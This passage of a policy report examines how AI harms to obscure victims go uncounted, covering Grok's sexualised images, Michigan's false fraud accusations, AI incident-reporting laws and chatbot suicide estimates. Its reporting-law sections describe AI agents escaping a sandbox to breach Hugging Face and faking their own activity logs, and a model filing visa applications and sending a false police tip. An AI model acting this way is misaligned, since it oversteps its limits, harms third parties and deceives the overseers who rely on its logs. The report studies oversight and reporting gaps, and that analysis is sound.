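The two best-known estimates of the sexualised images are 1.8 million and about 3 million. They look further apart than they are:

| | *New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| All images by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images analysed | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| Who counts | Women | Women, men and children |
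| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify those images as sexual or not. Its reporters then checked a selection by hand. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

The gap exists mainly because CCDH included men. Random error in a sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point either way, which is too small to explain it. The Independent reports that almost two million of CCDH's images showed women, which is close to the newspaper's figure for a slightly shorter period. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53 per cent of some 20,000 images from the last week of December showed people in minimal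 clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Together these figures imply that about 43 per cent of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent.

CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging a person's age from a picture adds uncertainty.

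None of these studies could determine whether the people shown had consented, and some users may have edited pictures of themselves. The estimates also count images rather than victims. In a lawsuit against xAI, a girl from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather made more than 7,000 images of her from one photograph.

Most of the people in the pictures were probably unknown to the public. About 6 per cent of the images in the AI Forensics study showed identified public figures, according to Computer Weekly. The episode became famous because there were so many images and Grok posted them where anyone could count them. Obscure victims can evidently attract attention as a group when the harm is public.

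#### What changed the product

Individual complaints don't appear to have changed Grok. X had rejected Minah's complaint months earlier. Musk's first comment on the controversy, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji, and on 5 January a woman whose picture Grok had altered was still posting "Immediately delete this".

By then, India's technology ministry had given X 72 hours to explain what it was doing, and French prosecutors had promised to investigate. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to reply (Ofcom, 2026). X limited Grok's image editing to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ). Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok two or three days later, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

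The timing and form of the restrictions suggest that they were mainly a response to legal pressure. X and xAI promised to block the generation of such images of real people in places where they are illegal, so a woman's legal protection depended partly on where the user lived. But the effects of publicity and law are hard to separate, because Ofcom opened its investigation after "widespread reports", and Fortune (2026) describes another regulator that cited complaints from the public. Complaints may have mattered mainly once they reached someone who could threaten X.

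The restrictions also focused on publicly visible images. Conger and colleagues note that the restrictions applied to Grok's public account on X but not to its separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. There is a case for starting with the public account, since publishing an image adds to the harm, but doing so gave less protection to the victims who were least likely to discover the images.

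The case with more publicity brought a slower change. In May 2025, Grok began to refuse requests about a day after the first coverage. In January 2026, with governments on several continents involved, the main restriction took at least 12 days. Musk's companies had much more to lose the second time, because the feature was new and heavily used. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement was the highest ever, though he didn't mention the images.

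The response is still incomplete. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was open in October 2026 and had not determined whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had met targets for reviewing reports of suspected illegal content more quickly. It also cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users told it those people had not consented.

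#### Private images of children

The girl from Wyoming appears in court papers as Jane Doe 4. Her stepfather allegedly used a photograph taken when she was 11, then traded the resulting material with others online. AI Law Wiki's *News Doe v XAI Grok CSAM Class Action 2026* (2026) reports that three other minors had filed a class action in March 2026, and Michigan Public (2026) reported in July that new plaintiffs had joined a suit against xAI.

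Unlike the pictures on X, these began in private, but xAI still responded. According to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, the lawsuit acknowledges that xAI sent a tip to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in February. But it alleges that the tip included only the original photograph, and that xAI then ignored police requests for the generated images and for information identifying the stepfather.

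In a separate lawsuit, xAI stated that it had sent the centre 73,604 reports in 2026, which had led to at least 244 arrests. Both the girl's allegations and the company's figures come from parties to litigation. If the figures are right, many children whose cases had no publicity received some kind of response. Sexual images of children are the exception among AI harms because the law requires companies to report them whether or not a case is publicised.

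### False fraud accusations in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to decide who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases by August 2015, and that an initial state review found 93 per cent of the cases it examined to be wrong. Later accounts, including a University of Michigan explainer (Ford School STPP, 2024), put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. The AI Incident Database covers all of them in one entry, *Incident 373*.

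The automatic accusations continued for nearly two years, whereas X restricted Grok within weeks. The harms were so different that this contrast alone is weak evidence about the effect of publicity. A false fraud finding arrives in a private letter and looks like an ordinary official decision, so each person accused could easily believe that theirs was the only mistaken case.

People with lawyers or official powers exposed the pattern. Three claimants brought a class action in 2015. The United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal non-profit, supported another lawsuit, which the state settled in February 2017. The state's Auditor General published critical reports in 2016, and by May of that year a member of Congress was calling the system "lawless", according to Michigan Public (2016).

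Comparing the victims with each other is more informative, because the same system had accused them all. The Auditor General found that only 8 per cent of fraud findings survived an appeal, so people who contested an accusation usually won. But many of the accused had never received a notice, and anyone who missed the 30-day deadline could lose wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the disputed amount. A man named Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address and ruled against him by default. It claimed more than $25,000 and took money from his wages, and he worked 12-hour days to cope.

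Nobody knows how many people who receive copyright notices stay silent because they have no defence. Michigan is different because the state reopened cases itself instead of relying on appeals. The 93 per cent error rate makes it very likely that most people who had not appealed were innocent too. Often they had not appealed because no letter had reached them.

The remedies were slow and uneven. The state repaid money it had wrongly taken, but resisted paying damages until after the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). A judge approved a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered about 3,000 people, roughly 7 or 8 per cent of those wrongly accused. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK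 To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) quotes the judge congratulating the lawyers on full compensation for everyone they "were able to properly represent", given the limits the Supreme Court had set.

Some victims came to light only through the litigation. Officials had said publicly that MiDAS began with new claims in October 2013. At a later hearing, a state lawyer disclosed that it had also searched older claims for fraud, going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who had filed the 2015 class action, worried that people accused over those older claims might have no remedy.

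## What reporting laws require and exclude

Lawyers, a union and a state auditor exposed Michigan's false fraud accusations. A law requiring companies to report AI harm to a regulator might expose such cases without publicity or litigation, and would create a record that didn't depend on what journalists chose to cover. But every such law has a reporting threshold, the level or type of harm at which a report becomes compulsory, and does little for people whose injuries do not meet it.

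Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had passed mandatory reporting rules specifically for AI incidents. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI.

### Who must report, and what

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems that assess job applicants, borrowers and people claiming public benefits. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A voluntary code of practice for developers of these models adds details such as deadlines.

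Both duties concern "serious incidents", which the Act defines as events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition excludes many harms that people would ordinarily call serious.

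California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. The texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It must be one of the following:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
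- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading its developer's or user's control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

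| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers and deployers | Providers of the most capable models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days under the code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after forming a reasonable belief |
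| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
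| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Anonymised yearly summary | Anonymised yearly summary |
| Can a victim file? | Can complain to a national authority that someone broke the Act | Article 55 gives victims no role | Yes, but the state need not review it | Yes, but the state need not review it |
| Start | Probably December 2027 for most systems | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

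Under both state laws, a 24-hour report goes to the police or another suitable authority. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that whistleblower protections are common in such rules but absent from the RAISE Act. Their absence could matter because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows about an incident.

### The EU's delay

The EU has postponed the rules that would help low-visibility victims most, those for high-risk AI systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and moved the date for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the systems affected. For AI built into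 regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

The postponement concerns Chapter III of the Act, and Article 73 is in a later chapter, so it is unclear whether the reporting duty is postponed too. But Chapter III also sets out which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

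Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the website Agent Liability EU, and the AI Omnibus did not delay it. So for now, the company behind a leading chatbot has a reporting duty in the EU, but a bank that uses AI to score borrowers probably doesn't.

### What happens to a victim's report

Members of the public and developers can both use California's reporting portal, according to the state Office of Emergency Services' page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the portal to ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A victim could provide the date and description, but the other two items require legal knowledge and information that usually only the developer has.

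California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Its yearly summary covers the incidents it has reviewed, so an unreviewed report from a victim would not be counted. New York's law has the same wording. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests, so researchers can't check a sample of them as they did with copyright notices.

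Frontier developers in both states must publish a way for people to contact them, but neither law requires a reply. New York's law creates no right for victims to sue over violations. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California's law has no such requirement. Some reports may therefore never reach California, and its yearly summary could shrink even if the number of incidents did not fall.

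### Three harms

Three invented cases show how much the thresholds matter. In the first, a frontier model gives someone expert help in making a nerve agent, which kills 60 people. In the second, a man kills himself after months of confiding in a chatbot that encouraged him. In the third, a public agency's AI system wrongly refuses a benefit to 10,000 people.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California and New York |
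|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent, 60 deaths | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| One suicide | Usually not | Yes, if the provider links the death to its model | Almost certainly not |
| 10,000 wrongful refusals | Only if they breach fundamental rights obligations | Only if such a model made the decisions and they breach those obligations | No |

A reporting law is least necessary for a nerve agent attack, since everyone would hear about it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that governments would learn little new from a law limited to mass death or enormous damage. This is slightly overstated, because the public could know about the deaths without knowing that the killer had used an AI model, which a report from the developer would reveal.

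Suppose emergency triage software keeps sending certain patients to the back of the queue, and 60 of them die over a year. The state laws would not cover these deaths, because they did not come from a single incident and the software did none of the three things that the definition of catastrophic risk requires. Article 73 would probably cover them once the high-risk rules apply.

One death is enough harm for two of the four categories in the state laws, but one also requires tampering with the model's weights and the other requires loss of control of the model. In the suicide case, nobody tampered with the weights, and the developer did not lose control in any ordinary sense. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that a chatbot that fails to follow its safety rules qualifies, though the argument would be weak.

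The EU's rules are more promising because they include deaths that a model caused indirectly. But a provider will report a death only if it learns of it and accepts that its model played a part. If the man's family never opens his chat history, the provider may not find out. A companion app built on a small model would usually fall outside both EU duties.

The 10,000 refusals are furthest from the states' thresholds. If each benefit were worth $5,000, the total loss would be $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion required. Even a much larger loss wouldn't count, because wrongly refusing a benefit is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. Neither state law would have covered the Michigan accusations, for the same reason.

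The AI Act treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, but a wrongful refusal counts as a serious incident only if it involves a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Refusals that fell mainly on one ethnic group would have a good chance of qualifying, while those caused by a random software fault would be less likely to.

Someone would also have to compare thousands of decisions to notice the pattern, as with the loan applicant. The AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, which could help. But as Mengesha and colleagues point out, the Act does not specify how to analyse the data, so a provider could monitor overall error rates without ever comparing them between groups.

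### The Hugging Face dispute

The state laws had their first prominent test in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that month that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

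Arnold and Llerena compared the breach with the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth instead requires that the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk. They thought the first two conditions were arguably met and the third, increased risk, was the hardest to satisfy.

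State officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office told the site the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

Later that month, outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This makes it easier to argue that there was deception but doesn't settle whether the breach demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena see a deeper problem in the definition, which requires a developer to work out what an incident shows about risk before it has to report, even though the report is supposed to help others work that out. The developer also has an interest in what it concludes.

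Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that no incidents have qualified or that companies have failed to report those that did. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the breach.

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The EU's code of practice treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, so OpenAI may have been required to report there but not in California. But GovAI notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with one another.

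The public has learned about such incidents from sources other than mandatory reports. GovAI credits independent researchers, government evaluators, voluntary disclosures by AI companies, and the companies that AI agents had breached. Hugging Face had the skill to detect a break-in and a platform to announce it, but most people harmed by AI have neither.

### The federal demand for disclosure

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, disclosed that a model being tested had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building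 Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It created channels for reporting to the agencies, but no federal statute sets a deadline for using them or a penalty for failing to report. The task force's "must" therefore has much less legal force than the state laws, although a company that wants the government's goodwill may not feel free to ignore it.

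The federal guidance is broader than the state laws in one respect. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses, so it would probably include the Hugging Face breach.

The same definition would miss most low-visibility victims. A system that wrongly refuses 10,000 benefit claims is doing the job its operator gave it badly, but it hasn't escaped control. The chatbot in the suicide case probably hasn't escaped anyone's control either. Under the guidance, tricking a model into misbehaving is not a control incident, even if the consequences for the victim are the same.

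How prompt a report seems depends on whether the delay is measured from the incident or from its detection. In another case Anthropic disclosed, one of its models sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The company was fairly prompt measured from detection, as under California's 15-day rule, but police criticised a delay of about two months. Neither state law sets a time limit for discovering an incident, so a developer that looks less carefully can take longer to report one without missing a deadline.

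### The case for a high threshold

A regulator with a low reporting threshold could receive more reports than it can handle, as the billions of copyright removal requests sent to Google in 2025 suggest. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 10,000 of them complained to a regulator each year, the regulator would receive 50,000 complaints, or about 200 every working day, and could easily miss a serious one.

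California's legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53's reporting system is meant to track "severe or high-risk events". AEI argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If the state can't enforce a broad law, a narrow one that it does enforce could well do more good.

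Copyright takedown volumes are a poor guide to how many reports a broader duty on developers would produce, because copyright owners gain something from each successful notice. The state laws apply to only a handful of developers, which have little to gain from sending too many reports. The risk of too many reports comes mainly from the public, and California and New York already accept public reports but let officials ignore them.

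Instead of ignoring public reports, an office could record the type of harm and the product in each one, publish the totals and investigate only a few reports. Even unverified totals could reveal a pattern, though the people who complain may not represent everyone harmed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the sorting of incident information in its list of early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

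### Proposals to widen reporting

GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and follow-up to make sure they fix the failures. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They argue that a law can cover many more events if it keeps the burden of each report low, for example by accepting periodic summaries of less urgent events.

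OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but after the Hugging Face breach it asked California to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

These changes would reveal much more about what happens inside AI companies, but they would do little for the people in the second and third cases. None of GovAI's recommendations would by itself require anyone to report the agency's 10,000 wrongful refusals, because the agency's system might not be a frontier model and the refusals are not near misses.

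Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, come closer to addressing low-visibility victims. They argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for AI agents, and that New York should consider how independently a system acts, what tools it can use and where people use it. Under such a test, a modest model that decides benefit claims could matter more than a powerful one with a lower-stakes use.

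Matias and Zhang also want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and use a model. This matters most for open models, which anyone can download and run, because a hospital or lender that uses the model can see what happens afterwards, while the original developer can't. They argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They call for independent reporting with strong conflict-of-interest rules, and for systems that make reporting cheaper.

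An independent channel would let victims report without relying on a company to recognise the harm, but their reports would often lack the evidence needed to explain it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system details and information about the system's tools among the things investigators need. Victims seldom have any of these. The paper recommends that developers and the companies deploying their systems keep such records and give them to investigators on request. Investigators could then make much better use of a victim's short account.

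Measures that encourage companies to report more candidly could disadvantage victims. Hoefer points out that a frank incident report can help a plaintiff prove what a company knew and when. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early reports. If these arrangements kept the reports confidential, regulators might learn more without the injured person learning anything. A law could avoid some of this conflict by requiring the company to tell the people affected as well as the regulator.

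### Legal duty and voluntary disclosure

The reporting record gives mixed support to the prediction that companies respond according to their legal duties. OpenAI notified the EU, where the rules are broader, and California officials say it did not have to report to them. But OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly and let outside investigators examine it, apparently without being required to do either. Hugging Face had already made the breach public, so publicity may have prompted these steps. Anthropic likewise reported the visa applications before the task force made its demand.

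Voluntary disclosures may also make companies look more forthcoming than they are, because undisclosed incidents aren't counted. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before. Voluntary investigations can also be limited. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities weeks earlier, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded.

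The prediction was originally about complaints from injured people, but these cases are about what companies tell governments. Nobody appears to have published evidence on how developers treat a victim's complaint under any of the reporting laws. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law doesn't require the summary to include how many people used the public portal or how many of their reports the office left unread.

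## What AI companies' usage data show that incident reports do not

A company that runs a chatbot can search its conversations for harm without waiting for a victim to report it. It can look for people who would never complain and count how many others faced the same risk. Companies keep most of this information private, but in October 2025 OpenAI published some figures on suicidal users of ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to compare harm in conversations with the cases in incident databases. Their comparison appears to be the most detailed of its kind for any AI harm.

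### Defining what to count

One study of chatbots and suicide might count deaths, another lawsuits and another bad replies, and nobody could compare their totals. Mengesha and colleagues therefore begin with a "monitoring question" that has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
| Opportunity | What exposes the subject to harm | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
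| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | The calendar years 2024 and 2025 |

The subject and opportunity together define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. The analyst estimates both for each period and compares how fast they grew. Mengesha and colleagues call the trend "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, "escalating" if both rise, and "unclassifiable" if the data are too weak to show a direction.

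A question can be too narrow to be useful. If it covered only teenagers who died by suicide, a database search would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a reason to revise the question.

### What the databases held

A language model searched AIID for incidents that matched the question and found two for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concern an individual suicide. Only six of the 2025 entries concern an individual who died by suicide, self-harmed or had suicidal thoughts. Another three report safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies, and the last three describe general patterns. One of these last three covers OpenAI's statement of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so AIID's small record of this harm already includes some company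 usage data.

### How the estimate reaches 4 million

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 850 million weekly users, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide. To get from this figure to a yearly number of bad replies in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues make five assumptions:

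1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, and grew steadily in between.
2. About 18 per cent of those users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots, which fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, matches its share of users. Dividing by this share gives the users of all chatbots.
4. In every week of both years, 0.15 per cent of the users of every chatbot had a relevant conversation.
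5. The chatbot's reply was undesirable in 60 per cent of those conversations until July 2025, in 20 per cent in August and September, and in 8 per cent from October to December.

These assumptions give the following approximate figures for the first and last months:

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week | 51,000 | 365,000 |
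| Relevant conversations per month | 220,000 | 1.6 million |
| Share with an undesirable reply | 60% | 8% |
| Undesirable replies per month | 130,000 | 130,000 |

Adding up the months gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. About 2.4 million of the first group and 4 million of the second included an undesirable reply. The rate of harm per exposure was therefore 2.4/4, or 60 per cent, in 2024 and 4/12, or 33 per cent, in 2025. The 2025 rate is about 0.56 times the earlier one. (Mengesha and colleagues print this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but correctly conclude that the rate fell.)

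They classify the trend as mitigating, with more people exposed but less harm per conversation. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, they give this classification 59 per cent of the weight, escalating 10 per cent and unclassifiable 32 per cent.

On the same assumptions, undesirable replies rose to roughly 600,000 a month by July 2025, then dropped below 250,000 in August, when the assumed failure rate fell to 20 per cent. By December they were back to about the level of January 2024, although use had grown sevenfold. Someone who read only the yearly totals would miss this drop and conclude that the problem was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

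### Weak points in the estimate

The failure rates are the weakest of the five assumptions. They come from OpenAI's tests, for which the company chose conversations likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often, so using these rates probably makes the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million too high. If every failure rate were a tenth as high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

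Such an error would affect both years equally and so leave the trend unchanged. But the trend also depends on how much the newer models improved on the older ones, and OpenAI's evidence on this is mixed. The assumed fall from 20 to 8 per cent in October 2025 is a 60 per cent reduction, close to the 65 per cent reduction in substandard replies that OpenAI estimates it achieved. The earlier fall is harder to support. The assumptions imply that the October version of GPT-5 gave 87 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the two models on 630 difficult replies found a reduction of only 52 per cent.

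If the clinicians' figure is right and the newer model failed 8 per cent of the time, GPT-4o failed about 17 per cent of the time, not 60. Using the 17 per cent rate, the 2024 total drops below 700,000, and harm per conversation falls by only about a seventh between the two years instead of nearly half. This is only a rough check, because the clinicians' review and the automated tests covered different conversations, but the estimated improvement depends heavily on which of OpenAI's tests the analyst chooses.

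The 0.15 per cent figure also has problems, some of which make the estimate too low. OpenAI counted people, each of whom might have several relevant conversations in a week. It also counted only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the monitoring question includes people who self-harm without wanting to die. The estimate could also be too high, because a conversation that continued for three weeks could count three times and some of the people OpenAI's software flagged were not at risk.

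Nobody knows whether the figure holds for other chatbots. Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who especially like apps such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, too few to have much effect on an average made up mostly of ChatGPT users. If these apps are more dangerous, the estimate would understate harm to teenagers, the group people worry about most.

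### A bad reply is not an injury

The 4 million figure counts conversations that went badly, and the six cases are individual people whose stories reached the public, so comparing them does not show that AIID misses almost everything. A chatbot can "fail to discourage" self-harm by giving a vague answer or changing the subject, and most people who receive such a reply presumably come to no physical harm.

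Estimating the number of missing victims would require knowing what share of bad replies contribute to an injury, which nobody has measured. The published data are compatible with a share of one in 10,000, which would mean 400 injuries in 2025, and with one in 500,000, which would mean eight. AIID's six cases would be 1.5 per cent of the injuries at the higher share and most of them at the lower.

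Mengesha and colleagues add that a full analysis should subtract any harm that chatbots prevent. Some users might otherwise have confided in no one or found worse advice elsewhere.

The comparison is still useful for deciding where to look, because it suggests that millions of people a year tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and that these conversations enter incident databases mainly when somebody dies or sues. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that studying harms this private requires surveys and data from the companies, because individual incident reports can't capture them.

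### How companies look for harm

Automated classifiers do most of the searching. These models score messages for signs of a particular problem, such as suicidal intent, and flag those above a chosen score. OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem and asked clinicians to review them. By September 2025, it was sending some conversations that showed acute distress to a model that applied safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

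A classifier can help people who would never report anything, but it can also miss them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some harmful content got past the company's filters, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI also found that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it was still working on how to respond to someone who mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another. Harm that builds up over months of separate chats, none alarming by itself, is therefore especially easy to miss.

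Slow harms can be measured, however. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15 per cent show signs of suicidal planning, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It found these signs by defining what to look for and then searching for it. Until October 2025, its standard safety tests for new models did not cover emotional reliance, psychosis or mania.

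OpenAI doesn't break these figures down by language. A classifier trained on few examples of how people express despair in Hausa or Tagalog will probably miss more cases in those languages, and readers could not tell from the published average.

Classifiers also monitor the user, who may not be the person at risk. The girl from Wyoming whose stepfather allegedly used Grok to make thousands of sexual images of her did not have to use Grok herself. A classifier could have flagged his requests, but it could not have alerted her. Harm to a loan applicant is even harder to detect, because the company that supplies the lender's model may receive only a list of numbers, with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

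#### Searching for patterns without reading the chats

Anthropic introduced Clio, a system for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for, in 2024. A model briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio then discards groups that come from too few users, so staff see broad patterns of use instead of individual chats.

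When Anthropic compared Clio's groups with its ordinary classifiers, it found that the classifiers had sometimes missed prohibited material when users asked Claude to translate it. They had also flagged harmless requests, such as those from job seekers who wanted help with their CVs.

Clio's privacy protection can hide low-visibility victims, because a harm that affects only a handful of users may never form a group large enough for staff to see. Lowering the minimum group size would let the company see more of these cases but would also expose more private conversations. Clio also can't show what happened after a conversation ended.

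#### Complaints, approval buttons and misuse reports

Companies also learn from users' complaints and ratings, but these depend on the user recognising the harm, and some users are satisfied with replies that harm them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the company suspected a combination of changes, including one meant to make better use of users' feedback. People may approve of replies that agree with them whether or not the replies are correct, so someone whose delusions a chatbot is encouraging could keep rating its replies highly.

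AI companies also publish reports on deliberate misuse, about accounts they have banned for hacking, fraud or propaganda. These reports can reveal attacks before the targets know about them. But the companies choose which cases to describe, and they usually can't see whether a fraudulent message fooled anyone. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate trends for cyberattacks and deepfake scams but had to label both unclassifiable, partly because attackers don't disclose their attacks and failed attacks go unreported.

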